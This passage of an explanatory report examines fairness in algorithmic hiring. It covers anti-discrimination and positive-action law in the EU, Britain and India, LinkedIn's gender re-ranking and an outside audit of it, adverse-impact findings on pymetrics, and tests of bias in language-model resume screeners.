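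The law gives permission earlier than it imposes duties. Providers of recruitment tools will have to examine their data for bias and take measures against it, but the Omnibus postponed these high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. A system that is already on the market by then escapes them until its design changes significantly, unless a public authority uses it. For everyone outside the high-risk duties, Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to look for bias at all. (A separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself was still before the legislators in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).)

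### Positive action in the European Union

A company allowed to hold demographic labels to correct bias may still not be allowed to prefer someone because of them. That depends on equality law, which permits positive action within limits that the Court of Justice set mostly in disputes over public jobs for women.

- ***Kalanke* (1995):** Bremen automatically gave priority to women who were as well qualified as their male rivals, wherever women held fewer than half the posts. The Court struck this down because the preference was absolute.
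- ***Marschall* (1997):** A similar rule in North Rhine-Westphalia survived because it let the employer choose the man if reasons specific to him tilted the balance.
- ***Badeck* (2000):** Among other measures, the Court accepted a rule in Hesse that at least as many women as men should get interviews where women were under-represented, provided that they met all the requirements. It reasoned that an interview is an opportunity and not the job itself.
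- ***Abrahamsson* (2000):** A Swedish rule let a university appoint a sufficiently qualified woman as professor over a better-qualified man. The Court rejected it.

In the ten-applicant example, *Abrahamsson* bars an employer from using group membership to choose the B with 0.80 over the A with 0.86, unless the employer regards their merits as equal. *Badeck* is more favourable to a method that only fills an interview list. It is probably the best authority in Europe for a fair ranking of qualified candidates by sex, but the employer in that case was the state, acting under a detailed public law. A private platform that applied a fixed target to every search, with no way to consider individual circumstances, would be closer to *Kalanke*. The directives on race and other traits also allow positive action, but the Court has said much less about what they permit.

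In Europe, impact claims are called indirect discrimination claims. In *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, Galdón-Clavell (2026) notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has a numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, so employers have no fixed ratio to aim for.

EU law now requires some companies to take sex into account when they choose directors. A 2022 directive set a goal for large listed companies of 40% of non-executive directors, or 33% of all directors, from the under-represented sex by June 2026. A company that falls short must generally give priority to a candidate of that sex when two are equally qualified.

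### The British tie-break

Britain wrote a similar compromise into section 159 of the Equality Act 2010. An employer may favour a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group in recruitment or promotion only if that candidate is "as qualified as" the other, favouring them is proportionate, and the employer has no policy of favouring the group. DetGreedy fails the first and third conditions because it moves lower-scoring candidates up the ranking as a matter of policy.

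An employer could try to get round this by defining "as qualified" loosely, as Cheshire Police did. The force treated all 127 candidates who had passed its interview as equally qualified, then gave preference to those from under-represented groups. Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man who had done well in the interview, sued, and in 2019 an employment tribunal found that the force had discriminated against him. Some of the 127 were plainly better than others, so the force could not lawfully use group membership to choose between them.

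However, the Act doesn't treat favouring disabled people over others as discrimination, so employers may guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the minimum requirements.

Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, but not for measures or decisions about a particular person. This condition covers a fairness audit but not a re-ranker, which uses the data to change where individual people are ranked.

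### Reserved places in India

In Indian public employment the law itself sets the target shares. The constitution allows the state to reserve posts for disadvantaged groups, and central government rules fix the proportions for jobs filled by open national competition:

| Category | Share of posts | First reserved post |
|---|---|---|
| Other Backward Classes | 27% | 4th |
| Scheduled Castes | 15% | 7th |
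| Economically weaker sections | 10% | 10th |
| Scheduled Tribes | 7.5% | 14th |

The last column comes from a roster that multiplies the number of posts by each group's share and reserves a post whenever the product reaches a new whole number. Four times 0.27 is 1.08, so the fourth post goes to the Other Backward Classes. Indian officials were already applying this floor in the 1990s, before Geyik and colleagues used it at LinkedIn. However, the roster counts posts in a service as they fill over the years, not places in a single list.

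The treatment of high scorers also differs. A member of a reserved category who gets in on merit, without relaxed standards, takes an open post and leaves the reserved ones for others. Suppose two of five jobs are reserved for B, and the best B applicant scores 0.93 instead of 0.88. The three open jobs go to the applicants with 0.95, 0.93 and 0.92, and the reserved ones go to the B applicants with 0.80 and 0.74, so B gets three of the five. DetGreedy would count the B applicant with 0.93 towards the target and give B only two jobs.

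Indian courts have also had to deal with overlapping groups, because places reserved for disabled people, and in some states for women, cut across the caste categories. In *Saurav Yadav v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2020), the state had denied police jobs to women from the Other Backward Classes who scored higher than women it hired for the open places. The Supreme Court ruled that the open women's places must go to women in order of merit, whatever their caste.

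In *Indra Sawhney* (1992), India's Supreme Court upheld the 27% quota for the backward classes but excluded their better-off members. It also said that reservations should normally not exceed half of all posts. A constitutional amendment in 2019 added the 10% quota for poorer people outside the other categories, bringing the total to 59.5%. The Court upheld the amendment in 2022 by three votes to two.

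Candidates prove their category with certificates from local officials, so the state doesn't have to infer it from their surnames. Forgery is one problem with these certificates, and in 2017 the Supreme Court held that people who had obtained public jobs with false caste claims couldn't keep them. The national quotas don't apply to private employers, who have no general duty to collect caste data or reserve places.

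## What happened when LinkedIn deployed a fair ranking method?

In LinkedIn's 2018 test, re-ranking made the gender mix of search results match the pool of suitable candidates almost exactly. The number of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted hardly changed. An independent audit published in 2025 found too few women near the top of the results. Both findings could be right, because the audit covered a cheaper version several years later and relied on names to infer people's gender.

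### The search system

LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search the site's members and send messages to those who look suitable. Hiring products brought in about 65% of the company's revenue, according to Geyik, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn*. The 2019 paper on fair re-ranking by Geyik and colleagues describes what happens when a recruiter searches:

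1. Many servers, each holding part of an index of hundreds of millions of members, find the people who match the recruiter's criteria. They also count the matches by inferred gender.
2. The system adds up the counts, and the resulting proportions become the target shares.
3. A first model scores the matches, DetGreedy re-ranks them to fit the target, and the top part of the list goes forward.
4. A second model scores this shorter list, DetGreedy re-ranks it again, and the recruiter sees the result page by page.

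The first re-ranking matters because the second can only promote people who are still on the list.

LinkedIn's models predict how likely a search is to lead to a hire, which depends on whether a candidate is qualified and whether they will answer. This put women at a disadvantage because the algorithms used behaviour, though not names, ages, genders or races, and men often pursue recruiters and new jobs more aggressively. John Jersin, a former LinkedIn vice president of product management, explained this in MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021).

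The team could add re-ranking as a separate service without rebuilding the existing models. They described it as a "fail-safe" that could work alongside better training data. The team tested only DetGreedy, partly because testing several methods at once would have left fewer recruiters for each comparison.

The software can handle any trait, including age, but LinkedIn used it only for gender. This was probably partly because the company had asked members about gender for years but began its wider US survey of members' identities only in 2021.

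LinkedIn based its target on the gender mix of everyone who matched the search because it wanted the top results to represent the qualified candidates, and because its customers wanted to find diverse talent. But any bias in who matches also biases the target. MIT Technology Review reports that men list more skills than women do, at lower levels of proficiency. Suppose 80 men and 30 women have a skill, but ten of the women don't mention it. A search for that skill finds 80 men and 20 women, so the target for women is 20% instead of 27%, and DetGreedy reproduces the error in its ranking.

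### The 2018 test

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked results to a randomly chosen half of its recruiters and the usual score order to the rest. Hundreds of thousands of recruiters took part.

| | Score order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent | Baseline | Within 1%, no significant change |
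| Messages accepted | Baseline | Within 1%, no significant change |

A MinSkew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means it had 99%. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users worldwide.

The first row exaggerates the original problem. A search counts as representative only if each gender reaches its rounded-down target at every depth of the list. If equal numbers of men and women match a search, a random order would pass this test over the first ten places only 3% of the time, so many of the failures under score order could have happened by chance. MinSkew is better evidence of a real imbalance. If 30% to 50% of a large pool are women, a random top 100 has an average MinSkew of about −0.1, much closer to zero than the observed −0.259.

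The improvement in both fairness measures mainly shows that the software worked as intended. LinkedIn also appears to have measured the results using the same inferred genders it used to re-rank people. If so, the test couldn't detect harm from incorrectly inferred genders.

The message counts are more informative for employers than NDCG because they reflect what recruiters and candidates did. They suggest that re-ranking didn't make the results noticeably less useful. But the counts combine men and women, so recruiters may have written to more women and fewer men, or they may have scrolled past the promoted women and written to the same people as before. Geyik and colleagues report no figures on interviews or hires, even though the models were meant to predict hires.

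The test also assigned recruiters, not candidates, to the two versions. The same woman could appear in both, so researchers can't simply compare candidates whom re-ranking helped with those it didn't.

### LinkedIn's 2023 framework

Five years after the test, LinkedIn published a general fairness policy that gives re-ranking a smaller role. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) divides fairness into "equal AI treatment", which every model should provide, and "product equity", which covers efforts to make outcomes more equal.

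For models that distribute scarce opportunities, including Recruiter search, equal treatment means predictive parity. People with the same score should have the same average outcome, whatever their group. If 30% of men with a certain score accept a recruiter's message, 30% of women with that score should too.

A ranking can satisfy predictive parity without being balanced. In the running example, sorting the ten applicants by score satisfies it if the scores are accurate, even though group B gets only one of the top five places. The paper therefore classifies the Recruiter re-ranking as a product equity measure. It acknowledges that predictive parity can preserve existing inequalities, and calls this a "conscious choice".

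Engineers who find a gap in predictive parity must look for its cause and try to close it without demographic data. They may use such data only as a last resort, if the benefits outweigh the risks. They should then prefer adjusting the model's output to changing its training, because the effect is easier to see. The paper gives privacy and the lack of clear legal procedures as reasons for caution.

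LinkedIn followed these steps with People Also Viewed, a feature that recommends profiles. Women formed more connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating them. The best method without gender data reduced the gap only from 13.3% to 10.7%. Adjusting scores separately for men and women eliminated it on past data. In a live test, the adjustment narrowed the gap and increased clicks and other actions on profiles by 2%. The team also checked whether greater visibility exposed women to harassment. Women accepted 23% of connection requests, up from 20%, and reported slightly fewer requests as unwanted.

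This case shows that using gender can make a model more accurate for everyone. It isn't evidence for re-ranking to a target, because the adjustment corrected scores that had been shown to be too low, while DetGreedy enforces a target without checking whether the scores are wrong.

The framework rules out changing scores using group labels with random errors added for privacy, because "we should not knowingly give a wrong score". The same objection applies to re-ranking with the genders LinkedIn inferred in 2018, since inferred genders are sometimes wrong.

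The paper describes re-ranking as "prior work" and as one possible equity strategy, so it is unclear whether LinkedIn was still using it in 2023. It also mentions gentler measures. Recruiter could alert users when women were under-represented in a search and suggest broader criteria, or hide candidates' names and photographs. Broader criteria can add qualified women to the pool, which re-ranking can't do.

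### The outside audit

Behzad and colleagues audited Recruiter search between December 2024 and May 2025 without LinkedIn's knowledge. They used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month after a free trial, because the full product is available only to established companies and costs many thousands of dollars a year.

The researchers ran 78 searches and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty were for job titles, such as "civil engineer", in the New York area, and they recorded the first 200 results of each. For the other 38, an OpenAI model turned real job adverts into detailed searches. The researchers narrowed these to roughly 1,000 results or fewer, the most that Recruiter Lite displays, so that they could see the whole list and calculate its gender mix.

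The auditors inferred gender from first names. Their labels matched manual checks of names and photographs for 95% of 5,700 profiles. Race was much harder to infer, and the audit found no consistent racial pattern.

In nearly every detailed search, women had less than their share of the first 25 places. The gap mostly disappeared by about the 75th to 100th place. The next table shows the average MinSkew over 328 rankings, and the value a random order would give if women made up 30% of a large pool.

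| First places counted | Average MinSkew in the audit | Worse-off gender's share of its target | MinSkew of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | 70% | −0.22 |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% | −0.14 |
| 75 | −0.247 | 78% | −0.11 |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% | −0.10 |

All four averages are significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn reported for the first 100 places after re-ranking. The last average is closer to LinkedIn's result before re-ranking.

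Rounding to whole numbers explains only part of this. A group with a 30% target can't have 7.5 of the first 25 places, but with seven its skew is only −0.07. When Behzad and colleagues subtracted the smallest possible skew at each depth in the 12 searches with the fewest hidden profiles, women still fell well short at the top of the rankings.

Hidden profiles are a bigger problem. Recruiter Lite hides the details of anyone more than three connections away from the user. The audit left those people out, but they still take up places in the ranking, so men and women can both appear to be below target at once. If hidden profiles fill 6% of the places, the skew for each gender falls by about 0.06. The averages in the table include searches with up to 15% of the results hidden.

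The audit's other figures suggest that the average imbalance was quite small. In the first 25 places, women were between four and five percentage points short of their share, and men were about one point short. When the researchers shuffled the lists at random, each gender was about three points short, presumably because of the missing people. The ranking itself therefore seems to have lowered women's share by about two percentage points, or half a place in 25. The imbalance was much worse in some searches, with women's skew near the top reaching about −1.5, which means their share was about 22% of its target.

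The direction of the finding is more reliable than its size. In the 12 searches with almost no hidden profiles, women consistently fared worse than men near the top of the results. But 12 searches are very few, and many were for software and other technical jobs. All the searches came from New York, and none reproduced how recruiters refine a search after seeing the first results.

### Who stays near the top?

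The audit also repeated most searches over five consecutive days, because a recruiter may return to the same search. It measured turnover as the fraction of a group's members in the top-k who were no longer there on a later day.

Women's turnover was about seven percentage points higher than men's in the first 25 places and four points higher in the first 50. Turnover did not differ significantly in the first 75 or 100. In the job-title searches, 81% of the women and 73% of the men on the first page had left it four days later.

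High turnover isn't necessarily unfair. LinkedIn may want to show recruiters new people, and a candidate may disappear because she has found a job, which the audit couldn't detect. Turnover also doesn't reduce women's share of attention as a group if other women take the vacated places, but it gives each woman near the top less time to be noticed. LinkedIn's published test measured single rankings and didn't address this.

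### Does LinkedIn still re-rank candidates?

Because the disparities shrink lower in the list, Behzad and colleagues think LinkedIn probably still applies some correction that uses group membership. Women's skew also jumps at the 25th, 50th and 75th places, where pages end, which could mean that LinkedIn makes some adjustments page by page.

The shrinking disparities are weak evidence. As a list gets longer, its gender mix has to approach that of the whole pool, however the system ranked it. Six of the eight searches that the researchers chose for their lack of hidden profiles returned only 111 to 166 people, so the first 100 places covered at least 60% of the list. The jumps at page ends are more suggestive, but average MinSkew was worst at the 25th place, where a system that balanced each page should do well.

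If LinkedIn was still running DetGreedy as it described in 2019, different gender labels probably aren't enough to explain the imbalance at the top. If the audit had randomly mislabelled 5% of the people in a list with 30% women that DetGreedy had balanced perfectly, the average MinSkew in the first 100 places would be only about −0.04. Hidden profiles could explain more of the imbalance, because DetGreedy might have filled a reserved place with a woman whom the audit couldn't see. Recruiter Lite may also rank people differently from the full product.

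The other possibility is that LinkedIn has changed or dropped the method. Behzad and colleagues acknowledge that their description of the system comes from publications several years old. LinkedIn doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the audit. It could settle the question by saying whether it still re-ranks by gender. The researchers ask it to document its current ranking methods and give auditors proper access, including test profiles that real recruiters wouldn't see.

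### Newer hiring products

LinkedIn has meanwhile begun to automate the search itself. According to ERE Weekly, LinkedIn started testing an AI agent called Hiring Assistant with a few customers in October 2024 and released it to all Recruiter customers as an add-on in September 2025. The agent turns a job description and the recruiter's notes into a list of qualifications, finds matching members and helps write messages to them. In September 2026, LinkedIn announced a second version with more personalisation and better matching (Hutchinson, 2026, *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*).

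It isn't clear whether LinkedIn balances the agent's selections by gender. If it does so in the same way as before, the agent also influences the target share of women, which depends on who meets the recruiter's criteria. Recruiting News Network's *LinkedIn's first agent Hiring Assistant expands availability globally after first year* describes how the agent helps recruiters adjust criteria that would make the pool too narrow or too wide. A recruiter can also name an ideal candidate for the agent to use as a model, which could narrow the pool to people with similar careers.

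LinkedIn has also rebuilt its people and job searches around large language models. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that applies a written relevance policy and determines which new versions the company launches. The paper names People Search and Job Search but not Recruiter, so it doesn't show how Recruiter now ranks candidates.

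## What do hiring tools in use do about fairness?

Most hiring tools whose methods are public don't adjust the order of candidates by group. Their vendors hide group labels from the model, limit how far its recommendations may favour one group, or compare the groups' selection rates afterwards. A tool can pass these checks on average and still be unfair for particular jobs. The checks also seldom cover the order in which a recruiter sees candidates.

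### How rare is fair re-ranking?

LinkedIn Recruiter is the only large hiring product known to have re-ranked candidates to meet target shares of demographic groups, and it is unclear whether it still does. Nobody outside the industry knows how many other companies do this without disclosing it.

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) reviewed the public claims of 18 companies that sell pre-employment assessments. Many of them existed to offer a fairer alternative to traditional hiring, but they generally kept their models and the employee data behind them private. Their practices varied widely. The review concluded that vendors were sensitive to concerns about bias but had no clear guidance on how to address it. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a summary by the same researchers, notes that the industry rarely discloses how it tries to make its assessments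 unbiased.

That review is now old, but outsiders still know little about the hiring tools in use. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that many government agencies and smaller companies screen applicants with unmodified general-purpose language models, but they lack reliable statistics, which they attribute to business secrecy. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of one vendor, pymetrics, under a non-disclosure agreement, and they know of no workable way to get data from other vendors.

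The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that fair re-ranking is rare, and somewhat better evidence that vendors who advertise their fairness describe other methods. For example, pymetrics (2023) states in a document on removing bias that it debiases each algorithm before use and then makes frequent checks on real applicants. A vendor that used re-ranking without advertising it would be hard to detect, since even LinkedIn's auditors couldn't tell for certain whether LinkedIn used it.

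### The usual substitutes

The simplest substitute is to delete fields such as name, sex and age before scoring an application, though other details often reveal them. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, generated about 61,000 artificial CVs with realistic links between sex, race, education and experience, and had language models score them. In 80 of the test cases, the CVs had no photograph and no field for sex or race. In 49 of these, sex or race still had a statistically significant effect on the scores that the researchers couldn't trace to education, experience, name or state. Chance alone would produce about four such cases.

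The researchers call this effect "direct", which is debatable because some of it may come from names. A text CV can reveal someone's sex only through its contents, mainly the first name, and the analysis grouped values together when a variable had too many different ones. The count also doesn't measure how large the effects were, but it does show that deleting the field for sex doesn't stop sex from influencing the score. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

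A more thorough approach is to drop the features that reveal a person's group. The developer trains a model, compares the groups' selection rates, removes the feature that contributes most to the gap, and trains the model again. But a feature that reveals group may also predict good work, so removing it can make the model less accurate. Many weak clues can also combine to reveal a person's group, even if none does alone.

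A developer can instead constrain the model during training. This resembles the fair training methods described earlier, but the goal is usually similar pass rates at a fixed cut-off rather than similar exposure in a ranking. The difference matters if the employer later uses the ranking. If the pass mark for the ten applicants is 0.70, they all pass and the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the five highest scorers, the ratio is 0.375.

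The last substitute is to test selection rates once the tool is in use. Testing can show whether the other measures worked, but it doesn't change anything by itself.

### A vendor that tried to remove bias

pymetrics combined several of these measures. Its online games measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. The employer's main influence on the model is its choice of employees to serve as examples.

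Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) inspected seven of pymetrics's models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The company paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there.

Bommasani and colleagues analysed data from 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the gap between groups was also statistically significant. They corrected for the false positives that would result from testing hundreds of positions.

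| Group | Share of applications recommended | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact on the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% of 883 |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% of 772 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% of 748 |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% of 877 |

Every group passed the four-fifths rule overall, which agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers. But about 82 positions (10.6%) had adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of applications from Black applicants. Without the correction for multiple tests, the share of positions rises to 17.6%. Chance is unlikely to explain much of this adverse impact, since the same test found adverse impact on white applicants in only 0.5% of positions.

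If Black applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of 39,986 applications would have succeeded, which implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points.

### How averages hide a gap

Suppose two jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate / white rate |
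|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 60 | 50 | 1.20 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 0.91 |

Job 1 fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, but the two jobs together pass it. A Black applicant rejected for Job 1 gains nothing from other Black applicants being recommended more often for Job 2.

Pooling results across jobs can even hide a gap that exists in every job. Suppose a tool recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for one job, and 40% and 20% for another. If three quarters of Black applicants apply for the first job and three quarters of white applicants apply for the second, the tool recommends 50% of each group overall.

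At pymetrics, a minority of positions could account for the whole difference between the average recommendation rates for Black and white applicants. Adding the 11,513 missing recommendations would raise the overall rate for Black applicants from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the problem, since architecture and engineering was the only category in which any group's combined ratio fell below 0.8.

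Auditors could easily make the same mistake under New York City's rules. Since July 2023 the city has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, and vendors may supply auditors with data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's own example appears to merge these data before calculating the ratios. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers covered by the law, which found that only 5% had posted an audit report and that 96% of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers have some discretion in deciding whether the law applies to them, so those that publish results may not be typical.

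### Why a constraint met in training can fail in use

A constraint in training equalizes pass rates only for the people in the developer's data. Suppose a model recommends 70% of people who do well in a certain game and 40% of everyone else. In the developer's test data, half of the white people and half of the Black people do well, so both groups have a pass rate of 55%. If 70% of one employer's white applicants and 20% of its Black applicants do well, the pass rates become 61% and 46%, a ratio of 0.75, although the model hasn't changed. pymetrics acknowledges that the applicant pool can greatly affect results and gives this as a reason for its later checks.

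The ratio can also fall below 0.80 by chance. If a developer relaxes the constraint until the ratio in the test data is exactly 0.80, the ratio among new applicants will be lower than that about half the time, even if they come from the same population.

Employers may also use more than the pass mark. The average position received 2,404 applications, of which pymetrics would recommend about 1,400, still far too many to interview. For some clients, pymetrics splits the recommended candidates into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others receive scores in five bands. Equal pass rates at the 0.5 pass mark don't ensure that demographic groups reach the top band at equal rates.

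Bommasani and colleagues couldn't see how pymetrics developed its models, so they can't say which of these explanations applies. They also had no data on job performance. The gaps would justify an investigation, but they don't prove that the models broke the law or that a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. The results may not extend to tools that screen CVs.

### Rejected everywhere

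The same data show another problem that equal rates across groups wouldn't solve. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any other position the person applies to within 330 days, so one poor performance can affect many applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the decisions had been independent and every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average, the figure would have been about 3%.

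Some of this excess would occur even with separate vendors, because employers tend to reject weak candidates whichever vendor they use. To show that the shared vendor matters, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The number of applicants rejected by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers had made the CVs about equally appealing, so the data contained few weak candidates. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a vendor.

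Researchers simulated the options open to rejected applicants by having 495 pymetrics models score 939 people. Each person was recommended by at least 52 of the models. But applicants would have had to apply for about 25 related positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough.

Reserving places by group might not help these people. If several employers use similar scores, the highest-scoring members of a group would get the reserved places at all of them.

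### A ranking that its user couldn't inspect

An organization that buys a ranking tool may know little more about it than an outsider. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform. Staff turn each vacancy into keywords and filters, TalentClue returns a list of profiles, and staff pick a shortlist for the employer. Galdón-Clavell's audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

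TalentClue didn't tell the agency or the auditors its matching method, the weight it gives each factor or the results of any fairness tests. The platform held the sex and age data that a fair re-ranker would need, but offered them to staff as search filters. Nobody recorded which filters the staff used or which candidates a search left out.

The overall results looked fair. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The shortlists looked different when the audit separated the jobs by type and pay.

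| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Minimum salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |

The audit couldn't determine whether the platform, the staff or differences between the candidates caused these gaps. It had no data on skills or work experience, and 24% of the records lacked gender. The data also contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. A search filter, a failure to register older people or a cut-off in the data could explain their absence.

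An audit's result can also depend on when it is done. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented attempt to correct it. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell by half.

If the agency wanted to re-rank candidates itself, it could at best reorder the profiles that TalentClue returned.

### What language-model screeners optimize

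Newer screeners use large language models to compare CVs with a job description. Vendors rarely publish what they train these models to do, but a research system built with a recruitment company gives some idea. *CONFIT v3* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that re-ranks the 20 CVs an earlier search system ranked as most suitable. The model re-ranks them for accuracy, with no target share for any group.

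During training, the model sees four CVs at a time, one of which belongs to a candidate whom the employer accepted. It earns a reward for moving that person up:

reward = (new NDCG − old NDCG) / (highest possible NDCG − old NDCG)

The model earns a reward of 1 for moving the accepted candidate from third place to first, and 0.26 for moving them from third to second. The reward doesn't depend on candidates' demographic groups, so the model learns to reproduce employers' past choices whether or not they were fair.

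The researchers improved accuracy by discarding examples in which an untrained version of the model rarely picked the accepted candidate, which left about 4,300 of 11,700. They did this because many of the discarded examples contained CVs that looked stronger than the accepted one, often perhaps because those people had never applied. But the same pattern could appear when an employer hired somebody with an unusual background, so the filter may remove examples that could teach the model to value such candidates.

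The researchers removed names, gender and age from the training data. But their prompt includes a checklist of mandatory requirements, such as age restrictions and physical fitness, that the model must apply if the job description states them. They advise against using the system in practice without methods to reduce bias, and know of little research on bias in such systems.

### Do language models favour particular groups?

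Recent tests find no consistent average bias against women or ethnic minorities, and some models favour them. Castleman and colleagues made nine models choose one CV from each pair of equally qualified candidates. The models generally chose white men least often, though GPT-5 treated the groups almost equally. For one job that required German, the differences were smaller or reversed.

The researchers suspect that training meant to reduce bias has overcorrected. If so, an employer that uses one of these models applies a preference it didn't choose. Unlike a target share, this preference varies in size by model and job, and nobody has tied it to the makeup of the applicant pool.

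The same study tested whether models could identify the better candidate when one CV contained an additional relevant qualification. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, choosing correctly 87% to 93% of the time depending on which model had written the CVs, while Llama 3.3 70B was correct only 44% to 50% of the time. In most of the errors, the model picked neither candidate. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger, newer ones generally did better, so current models may well make fewer errors.

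A small average bias can still matter in a ranking. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model used at Malt, the European freelance marketplace where they work. The model rated 172,800 combinations of artificial profiles and projects on a ten-point scale. A female or Arabic name changed the average rating by no more than 0.002 points, while too little experience lowered it by 2.25.

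However, the model didn't apply the same criteria to everyone. Having no previous work on the platform lowered scores by 0.07 points more for men with Arabic names than for men with European names. The difference is small, but it could decide who comes first when candidates have nearly equal scores. The model relied more on sociodemographic traits when the researchers had it rank profiles side by side instead of rating them separately.

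Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also found no significant average effect when they put different Indian surnames on the same CVs, including surnames associated with disadvantaged castes. But some individual scores differed sharply. When they removed two qualifications from a CV for a technology job, one model gave it 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In other cases, the surname associated with a disadvantaged group got the higher score, so differences that affect individual applicants can cancel out in the average.

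### The order in which a model reads CVs

Roy and colleagues found a much clearer bias towards whichever CV came last. They tested four models whose weights anyone can download, and all four picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. When it came first, two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time. With four CVs, tested in all 24 possible orders, the strongest was picked most often when it came last, and less often the closer it was to the top.

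This could turn an irrelevant difference between groups into a difference in ranking. If a recruiter uploads applications in the order they arrived and one group tends to apply earlier, a model with this bias would favour the other group, even if it ignored every sign of group membership.

A recruiter can reduce the effect of CV order by running the comparison in several random orders and averaging the results. Testing every order is practical for four CVs but not for ten. Averaging does not reduce bias that depends on the names or contents of the CVs.

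Scoring each CV separately avoids comparisons. Scores from 0 to 100 also reflected changes in qualifications better than a choice between shortlisting and rejecting. In one test, removing three required qualifications lowered a CV's average score from 72 to 59.5, but the same model still shortlisted it every time. However, the cut-off that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer that switches models and keeps the same cut-off may shortlist quite different people.

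## Does a fairer ranking change who is hired?

A fairer ranking can lead employers to choose more people from an under-represented group, but it usually changes their choices less than it changes the list. The evidence comes from online experiments and simulations. No published field experiment appears to have followed candidates from a re-ranked list to interviews and job offers.

The effect depends on how the employer decides. In score order, the top five of the ten applicants include one B, and DetGreedy's top five include two. Suppose the employer interviews the top five and hires one. If the employer's opinion of them is unrelated to their scores, each has a one-in-five chance, so re-ranking raises the chance that a B gets the job from 20% to 40%. If the employer's opinion matches the scores exactly, the A who scored 0.95 gets the job from either list.

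### Choosing helpers on TaskRabbit

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) used data from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire freelancers for short jobs. They built three lists of candidates in which women were the minority, and asked 1,079 crowd workers to act as employers hiring for moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. The candidates appeared in random order, in order of TaskRabbit's relevance scores, or in an order that DetGreedy had adjusted to move women up the list.

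DetGreedy generally raised the women's selection rate, but how much depended heavily on the job and the candidates. The effect was smaller in moving assistance, where participants tended to prefer men regardless of the order, and when the women's profiles were unlike the men's. Employers also see each candidate's record, which a higher ranking doesn't improve. In some lists the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left the rest of each profile unchanged, which helps to separate a preference for men from a preference for particular profiles.

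Re-ranking had little effect on participants who were already trying to choose a balanced group. Someone who wants two women among four hires will read down the list until they find them.

### What employers see, and how far they read

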